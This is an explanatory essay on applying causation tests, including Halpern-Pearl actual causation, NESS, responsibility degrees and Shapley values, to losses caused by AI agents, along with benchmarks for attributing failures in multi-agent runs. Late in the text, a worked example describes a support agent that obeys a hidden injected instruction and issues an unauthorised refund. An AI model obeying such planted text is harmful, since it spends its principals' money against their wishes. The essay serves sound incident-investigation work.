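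A harm can have several but-for causes, though people often look for only one. In *Holmgren v. State Farm*, a case that Open Casebook describes, a drunk driver ran a stop sign and hit another car. Her insurer refused to admit that running the stop sign had caused the collision, because the cause might have been her drinking, her inattention or her speed. The appeal court replied that these doubts showed "philosophical sophistication" but little respect for court procedure. The other factors were no reason to deny that running the stop sign was a cause, since all of them could have been causes.

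The test is so broad that far too many things pass it, which Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt regard as its main inadequacy. When a ship sinks with its cargo, the loss would not have happened without the bad weather, but it also would not have happened if nobody had built the ship or bought the cargo. They call these results "false positives". Under rule (a), the $40,000 payment depended on the two approvals, but also on the company's decision to automate its payments and on the employee who asked the agents to process invoices that morning. It also depended on the release of the underlying model, unless the agents would otherwise have run on another model that made the same mistake.

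Courts narrow the list partly by deciding first which conduct to test. In its summary of *Khan v Meadows*, the UK Supreme Court sets out six questions for a negligence claim, and those about duty and breach come before factual causation. The employee who asked for the invoices to be processed breached no duty, so a court would not ask whether the request caused the loss. After factual causation, courts apply limits on remote consequences, which remove more candidates.

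### But-for links do not chain

The but-for test can't be applied one link at a time, because a harm can depend on an agent's act, and the act can depend on somebody's breach, without the harm depending on the breach.

Suppose a filter should send invoices from new suppliers to agent B and all others to agent A. The filter fails and sends an invoice from a new supplier to A, which misreads the account number and sends $12,000 to a stranger. Agent B runs on the same model with the same instructions and would have made the same error. Let F be 1 if the filter fails, let E_A and E_B be 1 if agents A and B, respectively, make the error, and let H be 1 if the company loses the money. The equations are E_A = F, E_B = 1 − F and H = max(E_A, E_B). The actual values are F = 1, E_A = 1, E_B = 0 and H = 1.

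| Change | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Set F to 0 | E_A = 0 | The filter failure is a but-for cause of A's error |
| Set E_A to 0 | E_B = 0, H = 0 | A's error is a but-for cause of the loss |
| Set F to 0 | E_A = 0, E_B = 1, H = 1 | The filter failure is not a but-for cause of the loss |

In the second row the filter still fails, so B never receives the invoice and cannot get it wrong. In the third row the filter works, and B makes the error instead.

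Halpern and Pearl give a medical example with the same structure. A doctor treats Billy on Monday, so a second doctor does not treat him on Tuesday. One dose is harmless, but two would kill him. Billy got no dose on Tuesday because he was treated on Monday, and he is alive because he got no dose on Tuesday. But Monday's treatment is not why he is alive, because without it he would have had one dose on Tuesday and survived.

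Philosophers disagree about whether causation in general is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) cites David Lewis in favour and Christopher Hitchcock against, and adds that even the doubters accept transitivity in simple chains where the final effect depends on the first event. Ned Hall, whose work Halpern and Pearl discuss, distinguishes two concepts of causation, dependence and production. Production, in which one event helps to bring about another, is transitive, but dependence is not. Someone who insists that the filter "led to" the loss may be thinking of production, while the but-for test checks for dependence.

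The investigator must therefore run the test separately for the agent's act and for the human breach behind it. If the filter's supplier carelessly skipped its testing, the claim against that supplier depends on proving the third row of the table, not the first two. Testing the breach separately can also help a claimant. Suppose that under rule (b) one supplier provided both A and B and carelessly gave them the same untested instructions. Neither approval is a but-for cause of the $40,000 payment. But with properly tested instructions both agents would have rejected the invoice, so the supplier's carelessness is a but-for cause.

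### When an agent does nothing

An omission can also be a but-for cause, but the investigator has to specify the act that should have taken place and trace its effects. Suppose a monitoring agent should alert the finance team whenever a payment goes to a recently changed bank account, but it sends no alert about the $40,000, which the bank could have recalled within 30 minutes. Records show that staff open 80% of alerts within that time, and tests show that they recognise this kind of fraud in 60% of the alerts they open. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that an alert would have saved the money is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. This is below 50%, so the omission narrowly fails the test. If the agent had been required to block the payment until somebody reviewed it, how quickly staff responded would not have mattered, and the chance would have been 60%.

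*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares causation problems in AI cases with those in medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether treatment would have helped. The standard English example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. A hospital failed to treat a man who arrived with stomach pain and vomiting. He died of arsenic poisoning, but treatment would have come too late to save him, so the failure was not a cause of his death.

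A warning can also be useless because its recipient already knows of the danger. In *Garrison v. Deschutes County*, an Oregon case in CALI's chapter, a man fell from the upper level of a waste station after unloading his truck. The station had a 14.5-foot wall and no warning sign. He and his wife had used the station before and had talked about the danger of falling, so the court held that no reasonable juror could find that a sign would have made a difference. Similarly, a monitoring agent's silence is not a but-for cause of the harm if its alert would only have repeated what the finance team knew and had chosen to ignore.

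The investigator should check what the monitoring agent received before blaming it for staying silent. If the payment record never reached the agent, silence was the correct response to its inputs, and the investigator should apply the but-for test to the failure to deliver the record instead.

The company's scheduling agent and an agent at its accountants could also have noticed the changed account and raised an alarm. If either had done so in time, the company might have kept its money, so the but-for test alone gives no reason to treat their silence differently from the monitoring agent's. The monitoring agent differs in its assigned job, which its instructions or the supplier's contract should show. In a causal model, Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of alternatives by normality has a similar effect, because it is normal for a monitor to report a suspicious payment and unusual for a scheduling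 agent to look for one.

For a legal claim, some person or firm must also have had a duty to act. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of who might have one. The developer of a specialised tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. It is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not have foreseen. Professionals who use AI also have duties. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the Taskforce treats a lawyer's failure to review an AI system's output before giving it to a client as a form of inadequate oversight.

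## Applying an actual-cause test where but-for fails

The but-for test identifies no individual cause of the $40,000 payment under two of the three rules. Under rule (b), either checking agent's approval is enough. This is overdetermination, in which two events occur and each is enough to cause the harm without the other. Under rule (c), the first approval triggers the payment and the payment agent ignores the second. This is pre-emption, in which one event causes the harm, and a second would have caused it if the first had not.

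Halpern and Pearl illustrate pre-emption with two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down shortly before fire B would have. The house would have burned without fire A, yet many juries would regard fire A as the cause. Halpern and Pearl explain that the burning does depend on fire A if we suppose that firefighters reach the house after fire A but before fire B. Actual-cause tests generalise this idea. The investigator applies the but-for test while holding some other facts fixed, and definitions differ mainly over which facts the investigator may fix, and at what values.

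### The modified definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified two earlier definitions that he and Judea Pearl had published in 2001 and 2005. Under the modified definition, an event X = x is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. Changing X to some other value x′, while holding a chosen set of other variables W at the values they actually had, prevents the harm.
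3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, these are the conditions for a but-for cause. If X stands for several events together, each of them is part of a cause. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, as Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

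The alternative value x′, together with the variables in W and their values, is called a witness. It describes one imagined situation. An expert who says that an event was an actual cause should be able to write down the witness.

### Pre-emption under rule (c)

Rule (c) has the equations T_A = A, T_B = min(B, 1 − T_A) and P = max(T_A, T_B). That morning A's approval triggered the payment, so T_A = 1 and T_B = 0.

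| Change | Held at its actual value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | Nothing | T_A = 0, T_B = 1, P = 1 |
| A = 0 | T_B = 0 | T_A = 0, T_B = 0, P = 0 |
| B = 0 | Nothing | T_A = 1, T_B = 0, P = 1 |
| B = 0 | Any combination of A, T_A and T_B | T_A = 1, T_B = 0, P = 1 |

The first row applies the but-for test, which A's approval fails because B's approval would have triggered the payment without it. In the second row, the investigator fixes T_B at 0 because B's approval did not trigger anything that morning. Removing A's approval then removes the payment, so A's approval is an actual cause.

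B's approval is not a cause, because the payment doesn't depend on it whichever facts about that morning are held fixed. It isn't part of a larger cause either. Any set of changes that includes B and stops the payment must also include a change to A or T_A. Each of those passes the test without B, so the third condition excludes B.

The suppliers of A and B are therefore in different positions, although their agents made the same mistake about the same invoice 0.36 seconds apart.

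### Overdetermination under rule (b), and the 2005 definition

Under rule (b), P = max(A, B). Setting only A to 0 leaves P at 1, whether or not B is held at its actual value of 1, and the same is true with A and B swapped. Setting both to 0 stops the payment, so under the modified definition the two approvals together are the cause and each is part of it.

The 2005 definition gives a different answer because it lets the investigator set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. With B's decision set to reject, the payment goes out if A approves but not if A rejects, so A's approval is a cause by itself. B's approval is also a cause by itself, by the same argument.

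Without a further check, this freedom would let B's approval count as a cause. Under rule (c), we could suppose that A rejected the invoice, and the payment would then depend on B. The 2005 definition therefore also requires that the harm still occur in a series of tests in which the candidate event keeps its actual value. In these tests, the investigator sets some or all of the variables in W to their supposed values and returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values. B's approval fails the test in which A rejects, B approves and T_B returns to its actual value of 0, because nothing then triggers the payment.

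The 2005 version added the words "some or all" to the 2001 version because of an example in which one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not fire, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unfired gun was a cause of death, because the investigator could suppose that the second man had fired and the third had not. Under the 2005 definition it is not a cause, because the prisoner lives if the investigator supposes only that the third man did not shoot.

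| Rule | But-for causes | Modified definition | 2005 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Both approvals are needed | Each approval | Each approval | Each approval |
| (b) Either approval is enough | Neither | The pair, with each approval a part | Each approval |
| (c) The first approval triggers payment | Neither | A's approval | A's approval |

Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the 2005 one, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that 19 agents vote on which supplier to hire, with 17 choosing X and two choosing Y. If a third supplier, Z, was on the list and got no votes, the two votes for Y are causes of X's win under the 2005 definition. This is because the definition allows us to suppose that eight of X's voters had chosen Z, which leaves X with nine votes and Z with eight. If one of Y's voters then moved to Z, the vote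 would be tied. Under the modified definition, the votes for Y are not causes, whether or not Z was on the list.

The difference between calling an approval "a cause" and "part of a cause" matters less than it seems. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, follows a later suggestion of Halpern's and treats the two as synonymous for the modified definition. An expert witness should do the same or explain the difference, because a court could easily take "only part of a cause" to mean "a minor cause".

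### A vote among seven agents

Suppose seven agents review a payment, four approvals are needed to release it, and five agents approve. If any one of the five had rejected it, the other four approvals would still have released the payment. No single approval is therefore a but-for cause, and each of the five agents' suppliers can truthfully claim that its agent made no difference.

If any two of the five approvers had rejected the payment, only three approvals would have remained, too few for it to go through. Each pair of approvals is therefore a cause under the modified definition. Each approval belongs to four of the ten pairs, so each is part of a cause. The two rejections are not part of any cause, because turning a rejection into an approval could not have stopped the payment.

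*Causality and Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems* (Dastani, 2025) gives a theorem that helps explain such results to a non-specialist. A set of actions is a but-for cause exactly when the agents that took them could together have prevented the outcome, given what everyone else did. Here any two of the approving agents could have stopped the payment, but no single agent could. The theorem doesn't help separate pre-emption from overdetermination, because under both rule (b) and rule (c), A and B could have stopped the payment only by both rejecting it.

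Some harms depend on amounts rather than votes. In an example of Halpern's, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. The arithmetic is the same if two AI agents send 100 and 60 requests a second to a database, which fails:

| Load at which the database fails | Modified definition | 2005 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 requests a second | Each load is a cause | Each load is a cause |
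| 80 requests a second | Only the load of 100 is a cause | The load of 100 is a cause; the load of 60 may be |
| 50 requests a second | The two loads together are the cause | Each load is a cause |

The uncertain entry depends on the busier agent's rate settings, which have nothing to do with the other agent's conduct. If the busier agent could only have sent 100 requests or none, the smaller load never makes a difference, so it is not a cause. If the busier agent could also have sent 50, the smaller load would have pushed the total over 80, so it is a cause.

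### Degrees of responsibility and shares

An actual-cause test only classifies each event as a cause or not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, also give each event a degree of responsibility. The degree is 0 if the event is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the harm depend on that event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must change before the result depends on any one vote, so each vote's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, the result already depends on each winning vote, so each has degree 1.

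In the vote among seven agents, one other approval has to change, which leaves exactly four approvals, each of them critical. So k = 1, and each of the five approvals has degree 1/2.

The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides a total among contributors. For each order in which the five approvals could arrive, the agent whose approval brings the count to four is credited with the whole payment. Each agent comes fourth in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each agent's share is 24/120 = 1/5. In general, v(S) is 1 if approvals from the agents in a set S would have been enough for the payment, and 0 if not. Agent i's share is the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all the orders, where S is the set of agents that came before i.

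| Case | Degree of responsibility | Sum | Shapley share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (a) | 1 each | 2 | 1/2 each | 1 |
| Rule (b) | 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 each | 1 |
| Four of seven approve | 1 each | 4 | 1/4 each | 1 |
| Five of seven approve | 1/2 each | 2.5 | 1/5 each | 1 |
| All seven approve | 1/4 each | 1.75 | 1/7 each | 1 |

The Shapley shares always sum to 1 because in each order exactly one agent completes the majority and receives the full credit of 1, and averaging over the orders preserves that total. A degree of responsibility measures how far a single event was from being critical. Several events can be equally close, so the degrees have no fixed total, and their sum of 1 under rule (b) is a coincidence.

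Firms dividing one loss need shares that sum to 1, but engineers may get more from the degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest it as a measure of fault tolerance, because a component with degree 1 can cause the failure without any other component going wrong.

Shapley shares also fail to reflect pre-emption. Under rule (c), each share is 1/2, although B's approval triggered nothing. The shares are the same as under rule (b) because v depends only on which agents approved, and both rules lead to the same payments for every combination of approvals. It is safer to run an actual-cause test first and divide the loss only among the events that pass. The shares also depend on which agents are counted as contributors. If we treat all seven reviewers as potential approvers, each gets 1/7, including the two that rejected the payment, because the shares then measure voting power before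 the vote rather than what each reviewer did.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern calls the formula 1/(k + 1) "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^k sometimes fits intuition better. When all seven agents approve, the second formula would reduce each agent's degree from 1/4 to 1/8. He also considers giving some variables more weight than others. Because the degrees depend on these choices, nobody should present them to a court as measured quantities.

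Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Suppose B's supplier expected its agent to answer second and thought rules (a), (b) and (c) equally likely. Its degree of blame is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/2, even if the rule turns out to have been (c). What the supplier should have known may matter more in law, in which case the calculation uses the probabilities it should have assigned.

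### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test for redundant causes from earlier ideas of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an event is a cause of a harm if some set of conditions that actually existed was sufficient for the harm, and would not have been sufficient without that event.

Under rule (b), A's approval is a cause because the set containing only that approval is sufficient for the payment, and removing it leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient. B's approval is a cause for the same reason. In the vote among seven agents, any four approvals form a sufficient set and any three do not, so each of the five approvals is a cause. The fifth approval could replace one removed from a set of four, but it does not count because it is outside the set. This is the main difference from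 the but-for test, which also considers whatever else was present that could have brought about the harm.

Under rule (c), a sufficient set for a payment triggered by B must include two conditions, that B approved and that no earlier approval had triggered the payment. The second condition was false when B's approval arrived, so B's approval is not a cause.

That result depends on being strict about what counts as sufficient, and Halpern objects that the NESS test does not define sufficiency. In his version of Wright's example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking were enough to ensure her death with or without that condition, because either she was alive when the poison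 took effect and it killed her, or she was already dead. He also asks where the list of conditions should stop, since somebody could add that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) answers this with structural equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for an event only if it fixes the event's value through the event's own equation, whatever values the other variables take. A cause further back must be linked to the harm by a chain of such steps. A's approval has such a chain under rule (c), because A = 1 fixes T_A = 1, which fixes P = 1. B's approval does not, because T_B was 0 and contributed nothing to the payment. The equations also determine which conditions belong on the list, although the modeller still has to defend the equations.

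Chains bring back the problem of transitivity. Suppose that A had correctly rejected the invoice and B had approved it. A's rejection left T_A at 0, which together with B's approval made T_B = 1, which triggered the payment. Each step passes the NESS test, so rejecting a fraudulent invoice counts as a cause of paying it. To prevent this, Beckers also requires that the event made a difference to how the harm came about, meaning that some alternative to the event would not have led to the harm along the same chain or part of it. If A had approved, the payment would have followed through T_A alone, which is part of the chain from the rejection, so the rejection is not a cause. A's actual approval still is, because a rejection would have led to the payment only through T_B, which was not part of the actual chain.

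In his 2021 paper, Beckers combines six meanings of "sufficient" with two meanings of "necessary" to get twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to the modified definition. An expert who uses the modified definition can therefore tell a court that it formalizes the idea behind NESS, which the 2001 and 2005 definitions do not.

### An agent that copies another

If agent B copies A's verdict under rule (b), only A's approval is a but-for cause. Under the modified definition, B's approval is neither a cause nor part of one. If A is held at "approved", the payment still goes through whatever B does, and the pair of approvals is not minimal because A's is enough by itself.

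Beckers relates an objection by Rosenberg and Glymour to this kind of result. In their example, an obedient gang joins its leader in shooting a victim, and any one shot would have been fatal. Under the modified definition, only the leader caused the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". Under the 2005 definition, NESS and the definition Beckers prefers, the followers' shots are causes too.

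B's copied verdict added no information, which is a fair argument for the modified definition. But the company paid for two independent checks, and it would be odd if B's supplier escaped a finding of causation because B had not done its own check. Where one agent has read another's verdict, the investigator should report the NESS result as well.

### Adding variables to change the answer

Halpern uses a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started to show that adding one variable can change the verdict. We can do the same to rule (b) by adding a variable Q for "only B approved", so that Q = min(B, 1 − A) and P = max(A, Q). Every combination of approvals still gives the same payment outcome. But now we can hold Q at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0, which stops the payment. This makes A's approval the sole cause, and B's is no longer part of any cause.

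Halpern regards this as a feature, because including Q shows that the modeller cares whether the payment was due to A. A's supplier would reasonably call it a trick, and could add a variable for "only A approved", which makes B's approval the sole cause. The equations for Q and for T_B in rule (c) have the same form, so any reason to treat them differently has to come from evidence. T_B describes something the payment agent did, which was to act on one approval and ignore the other. If nothing in the payment agent's code or records corresponds to Q, the expert has no good reason to include it.

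Sometimes the equations leave out something that matters. Suppose a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights if at least two switches are in the same position. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. Intuitively, the switch at 1 did not help to light the lamp. Now suppose instead that the lamp lights if there is some position that no switch is in. This rule lights the lamp in exactly the same cases, but the switch at 1 now seems to have helped by not being in position 0. Halpern responds by adding variables for the mechanism, so that the definitions can give different answers for the two lamps.

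### What counts as normal

People can also judge cases with the same equations differently because some alternatives seem far-fetched. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, which is the same structure as rule (b). Most people would deny that the antidote was a cause of survival, but it is a cause under the 2005 definition and part of a cause under the modified definition.

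The usual reply is to consider only situations at least as normal as the actual one, as Halpern and Hitchcock propose. Poisoned coffee without an antidote is less normal than the actual situation, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. For the payment, the imagined situation is one in which both checking agents reject a fraudulent invoice. The company bought them to do that, so the approvals still count as causes.

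The filter that sent an invoice to agent A instead of agent B is a harder case. Its failure was not a but-for cause of the loss, because B would have made the same error. Under the modified definition the failure is a cause, because the company keeps its money if we suppose that the filter worked and hold fixed the fact that B made no error. But B made no error only because it never saw the invoice. Halpern discusses an example with the same structure, in which an engineer switches a train between two tracks that later rejoin, and he rules out the corresponding situation as abnormal. If we likewise rule out the situation in which B sees the invoice and makes no error, the filter's failure is not a cause of the loss.

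It also causes trouble for the modified definition under rule (c). A's approval passed the test there because we supposed that A had rejected, B had approved, and the payment agent had still not acted on B's approval, which breaks the payment agent's own rule. Chockler and Halpern see the same difficulty in the story of Suzy and Billy, where we must suppose that Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses. If we exclude such situations, A's approval no longer passes on its own, and the pair of approvals becomes the cause, as under rule (b). The 2005 definition avoids this because it lets us suppose that B rejected the invoice, which is normal. It can therefore still identify A's approval as the only cause under rule (c) when abnormal situations are excluded, although A's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2.

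No single definition gives the intuitive answer in all these cases. An expert can still choose the definition and the standard of normality before seeing which party these favour, and then check whether other definitions give the same result. The choice matters only if the results differ, and the reason is then usually something specific that the parties can argue about, such as whether B copied A.

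### The cost of searching, and agents that react to each other

Testing one event under the modified definition can mean trying every possible set of variables to hold fixed. With 20 other variables there are about a million sets, and with 40 about a trillion. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete for a single event, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Testing under the 2005 definition is harder still. The seven-agent vote is easy by comparison. A computer can try a million sets quickly if the equations are written down, but not if each trial means running several language models again.

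Showing that an event was a cause takes less work than showing that it was not, because one witness is enough and the other side can check it with a single calculation. Anyone who denies that the event was a cause has to rule out every possible witness or find a shortcut, such as the argument that B's approval under rule (c) could never change T_A.

Unlike fires and rocks, AI agents choose their actions in response to what others have done, which makes causation harder to test. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this in a standard mathematical model of several agents that each see only part of the situation. They add a variable for each agent's information state, meaning everything its choice depends on. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would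 have had the same information in the imagined situation. The investigator may also change actions outside the cause, but only where the agent's information would have been different. When B copies A, B's approval is not a cause under this definition either, because a rejection by A would have changed what B read.

They tested the definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, in which the agents took 12 actions in total. In most games, the modified definition counted at least two actions that broke the rule about information. Correcting for this and for causes that were not minimal changed the agents' total degrees of responsibility by a maximum of between 50% and 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated them. These figures show that the choice of definition can matter a great deal, but not how much it would matter in other settings, such as a deployment of language models,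 which is much more complex than a card game.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces the computation with a search method that uses a limited number of trials on the most promising combinations. In three card games, it almost always came closer to the correct degrees of responsibility than random or exhaustive search under the same limit. Randomness in the agents' choices was a larger obstacle, because different sets of equations can fit the same probabilities but give different results for what would have happened after a different action. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic could not determine the random values behind a game, they averaged over the plausible ones, and sometimes even unlimited computing would not have given a good approximation.

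## Testing the answer by re-running the agents

In the invoice examples, the payment agent followed a fixed rule, so anyone could set A's verdict to "reject" and compute whether the money would still have gone out. A payment agent that runs on a language model has no such rule. It chooses what to do based on the verdicts and everything else in its context, and partly by chance. The log contains only the choice it made, so if it read "approved" and paid, we can't tell from the log what it would have done after reading "rejected".

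An investigator can fill this gap by reading the transcript, or having a language model read it, and judging which step was decisive. The investigator can also test that step by restoring the agents to the moment before it, changing it and letting them run on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. This seems right for any step whose effect depends on what a language model did next, but it goes too far where the investigator has the equations, since the calculation under rule (a) needs no re-run.

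### Finding the decisive step by reading

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Attribution was difficult partly because those logs recorded what each agent produced but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that nobody could reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full records, including each agent's inputs, configuration and exchanges with tools. Given these records and the correct answer to the task, their best method for reading transcripts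 identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the information about the system's design, it identified the agent in 54% of cases and the step in 17%, a proportionally larger drop for the step. Since a negligence claim must identify the act as well as the agent, missing inputs hurt a claimant more than the agent-level figure suggests.

A third benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which Liu, Xi and colleagues released in 2026, avoids human labels. Its makers replayed successful runs exactly up to some point and then injected an error, so they knew where each of the 12,326 failures began. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, tested methods on all three benchmarks. Their own method trains a small network on the internal activations of an open language model as it processes the transcript. These are the shares of runs in which a method picked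 the labelled step:

| Benchmark | Runs | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | Trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 124 | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 58 | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, teams assembled for each task | 85 | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, teams with fixed roles | 90 | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | 1,251 | 26% | 64% | 91% |

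The last row is much better than the others, but it is a poor guide to real incidents. Jin and colleagues trained their method on other runs from the same benchmark, where every error was injected. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing, when it read the whole transcript at once. Reading forward probably works well here because these runs were sound until the injection, so the first error a reader notices is usually the right answer. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum.

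*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives direct evidence that injected errors are easier to spot for the wrong reasons. On a benchmark that mixes injected and natural errors, a classifier reading one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on injected errors made up for worse results on natural ones. On another set of runs, fine-tuned models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but they had learned to look for the place where the agent's reasoning stopped. Adding more reasoning after that place lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

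In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they tested. They also replayed 596 failures of simulated customer-service agents to look for an action that had put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66. In the rest, the agent had stopped while it could still have succeeded. By convention, the label in those cases goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. On the failures with a confirmed step, blaming the last step did about as well as chance. An investigator should therefore treat a case where the agent gave up as an omission, and not expect to find a decisive step.

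### Why several answers can be right

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts each marked every step they considered responsible in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, someone who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame the decision to write code, while someone who accepts either approach will blame a later bug.

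The benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Suppose one agent misreads an account number and a checking agent approves it. Jin and colleagues use the definition from Who&When, under which the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success, which here is the misreading. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the checking agent if catching the error was its job, because the run could still have recovered until then. Under the but-for test, both steps are causes. A method that names the misreading would score zero for this case on TraceElephant, even though a court could accept that answer.

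In and colleagues conclude that earlier results made language models look worse at attribution than they are. They ran each model three times and compared its ranking of suspect steps with the experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On hand-built systems, the best single model scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. Combinations of three different models scored between 0.48 and 0.50. These scores are well above chance but far from perfect agreement with the experts, so they support using several models to list suspect steps more than they support accepting the models' attributions.

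Re-running can then test the suspected steps. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models 62 failed runs and let each model choose one step and one replacement action. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over replaying the original action, though no model could repair five of the runs. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adding re-runs raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, but accuracy was still measured against the experts' labels, so a re-run that correctly identified a different step would have counted as a mistake.

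### Redrawing one decision

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, asks whether the harm would have happened if the same agent had made the same decision again. It has four steps:

1. Restore what the agent had in front of it just before the decision, including its instructions, its list of tools and all earlier messages.
2. Keep every earlier action as recorded, and draw this decision again from the same model.
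3. Let the agent choose everything afterwards afresh, and score whether the harm occurs.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the rate of harm with the recorded run, with a confidence interval for the difference.

There is a complication in step 3, because redrawing an early decision also redraws all the later ones. Take Shah's support agent again, which looks up an order, decides to obey the hidden instruction and issues the refund. Suppose it obeys such a message 40% of the time and, once it has decided to, always issues the refund. The recorded run ended in a refund, so the comparison is with 100%:

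| Step redrawn | Runs ending in a refund | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| Deciding to refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | None |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision only because redrawing it gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment. Here that is the decision to refund, because redrawing any later step would not have saved the money.

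The rule can also miss a cause. Shah tested the method on a simulated run in which the harm occurs only if two steps both go wrong. His figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the harm rate falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the later step reduces the rate to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing everything removes only 0.91. The rule would name only the later step, even though getting either step right would have prevented the harm, which makes each one a but-for cause.

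For such cases Shah also computes Shapley values, which average each step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. Holding one bad step fixed raises the harm rate by 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if the other is redrawn, and by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if the other is also held fixed. The average of these, 0.455, is the Shapley value of each bad step. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two bad steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

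This shows that the calculation works when the right answer is known. Shah validated the method only on simulated models in which one or two steps mattered, so this doesn't establish how well it works on real incidents. The demonstrations also used imitation tools that could not send money or delete anything. If a language model labels which runs ended badly, its errors add noise, so Shah prefers a fixed rule, such as checking whether the account balance changed.

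Redrawing one decision can miss the same causes that the but-for test misses. Under rule (b), where either approval releases the payment, redrawing only A's verdict leaves the payment rate at 100% because B has also approved, so the investigator has to change both verdicts. Under rule (c), where the first approval triggers the payment, the investigator can change A's verdict and stop the payment agent from acting on B's, which reproduces the witness from the modified definition.

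Redrawing a decision also produces a typical act for that model, which may be just as careless as the recorded one. Shah's program has other operations that suit legal questions better. One forces the agent to take a specified action, such as comparing the bank details with the vendor records. Another switches to a different model from that step on, which fits a claim that the supplier should have deployed the certified version.

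### Replacing a step with a correction

*CausalFlow* tries three proposed corrections to a decision instead of redrawing it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one succeeds. Across four sets of tasks, the corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%.

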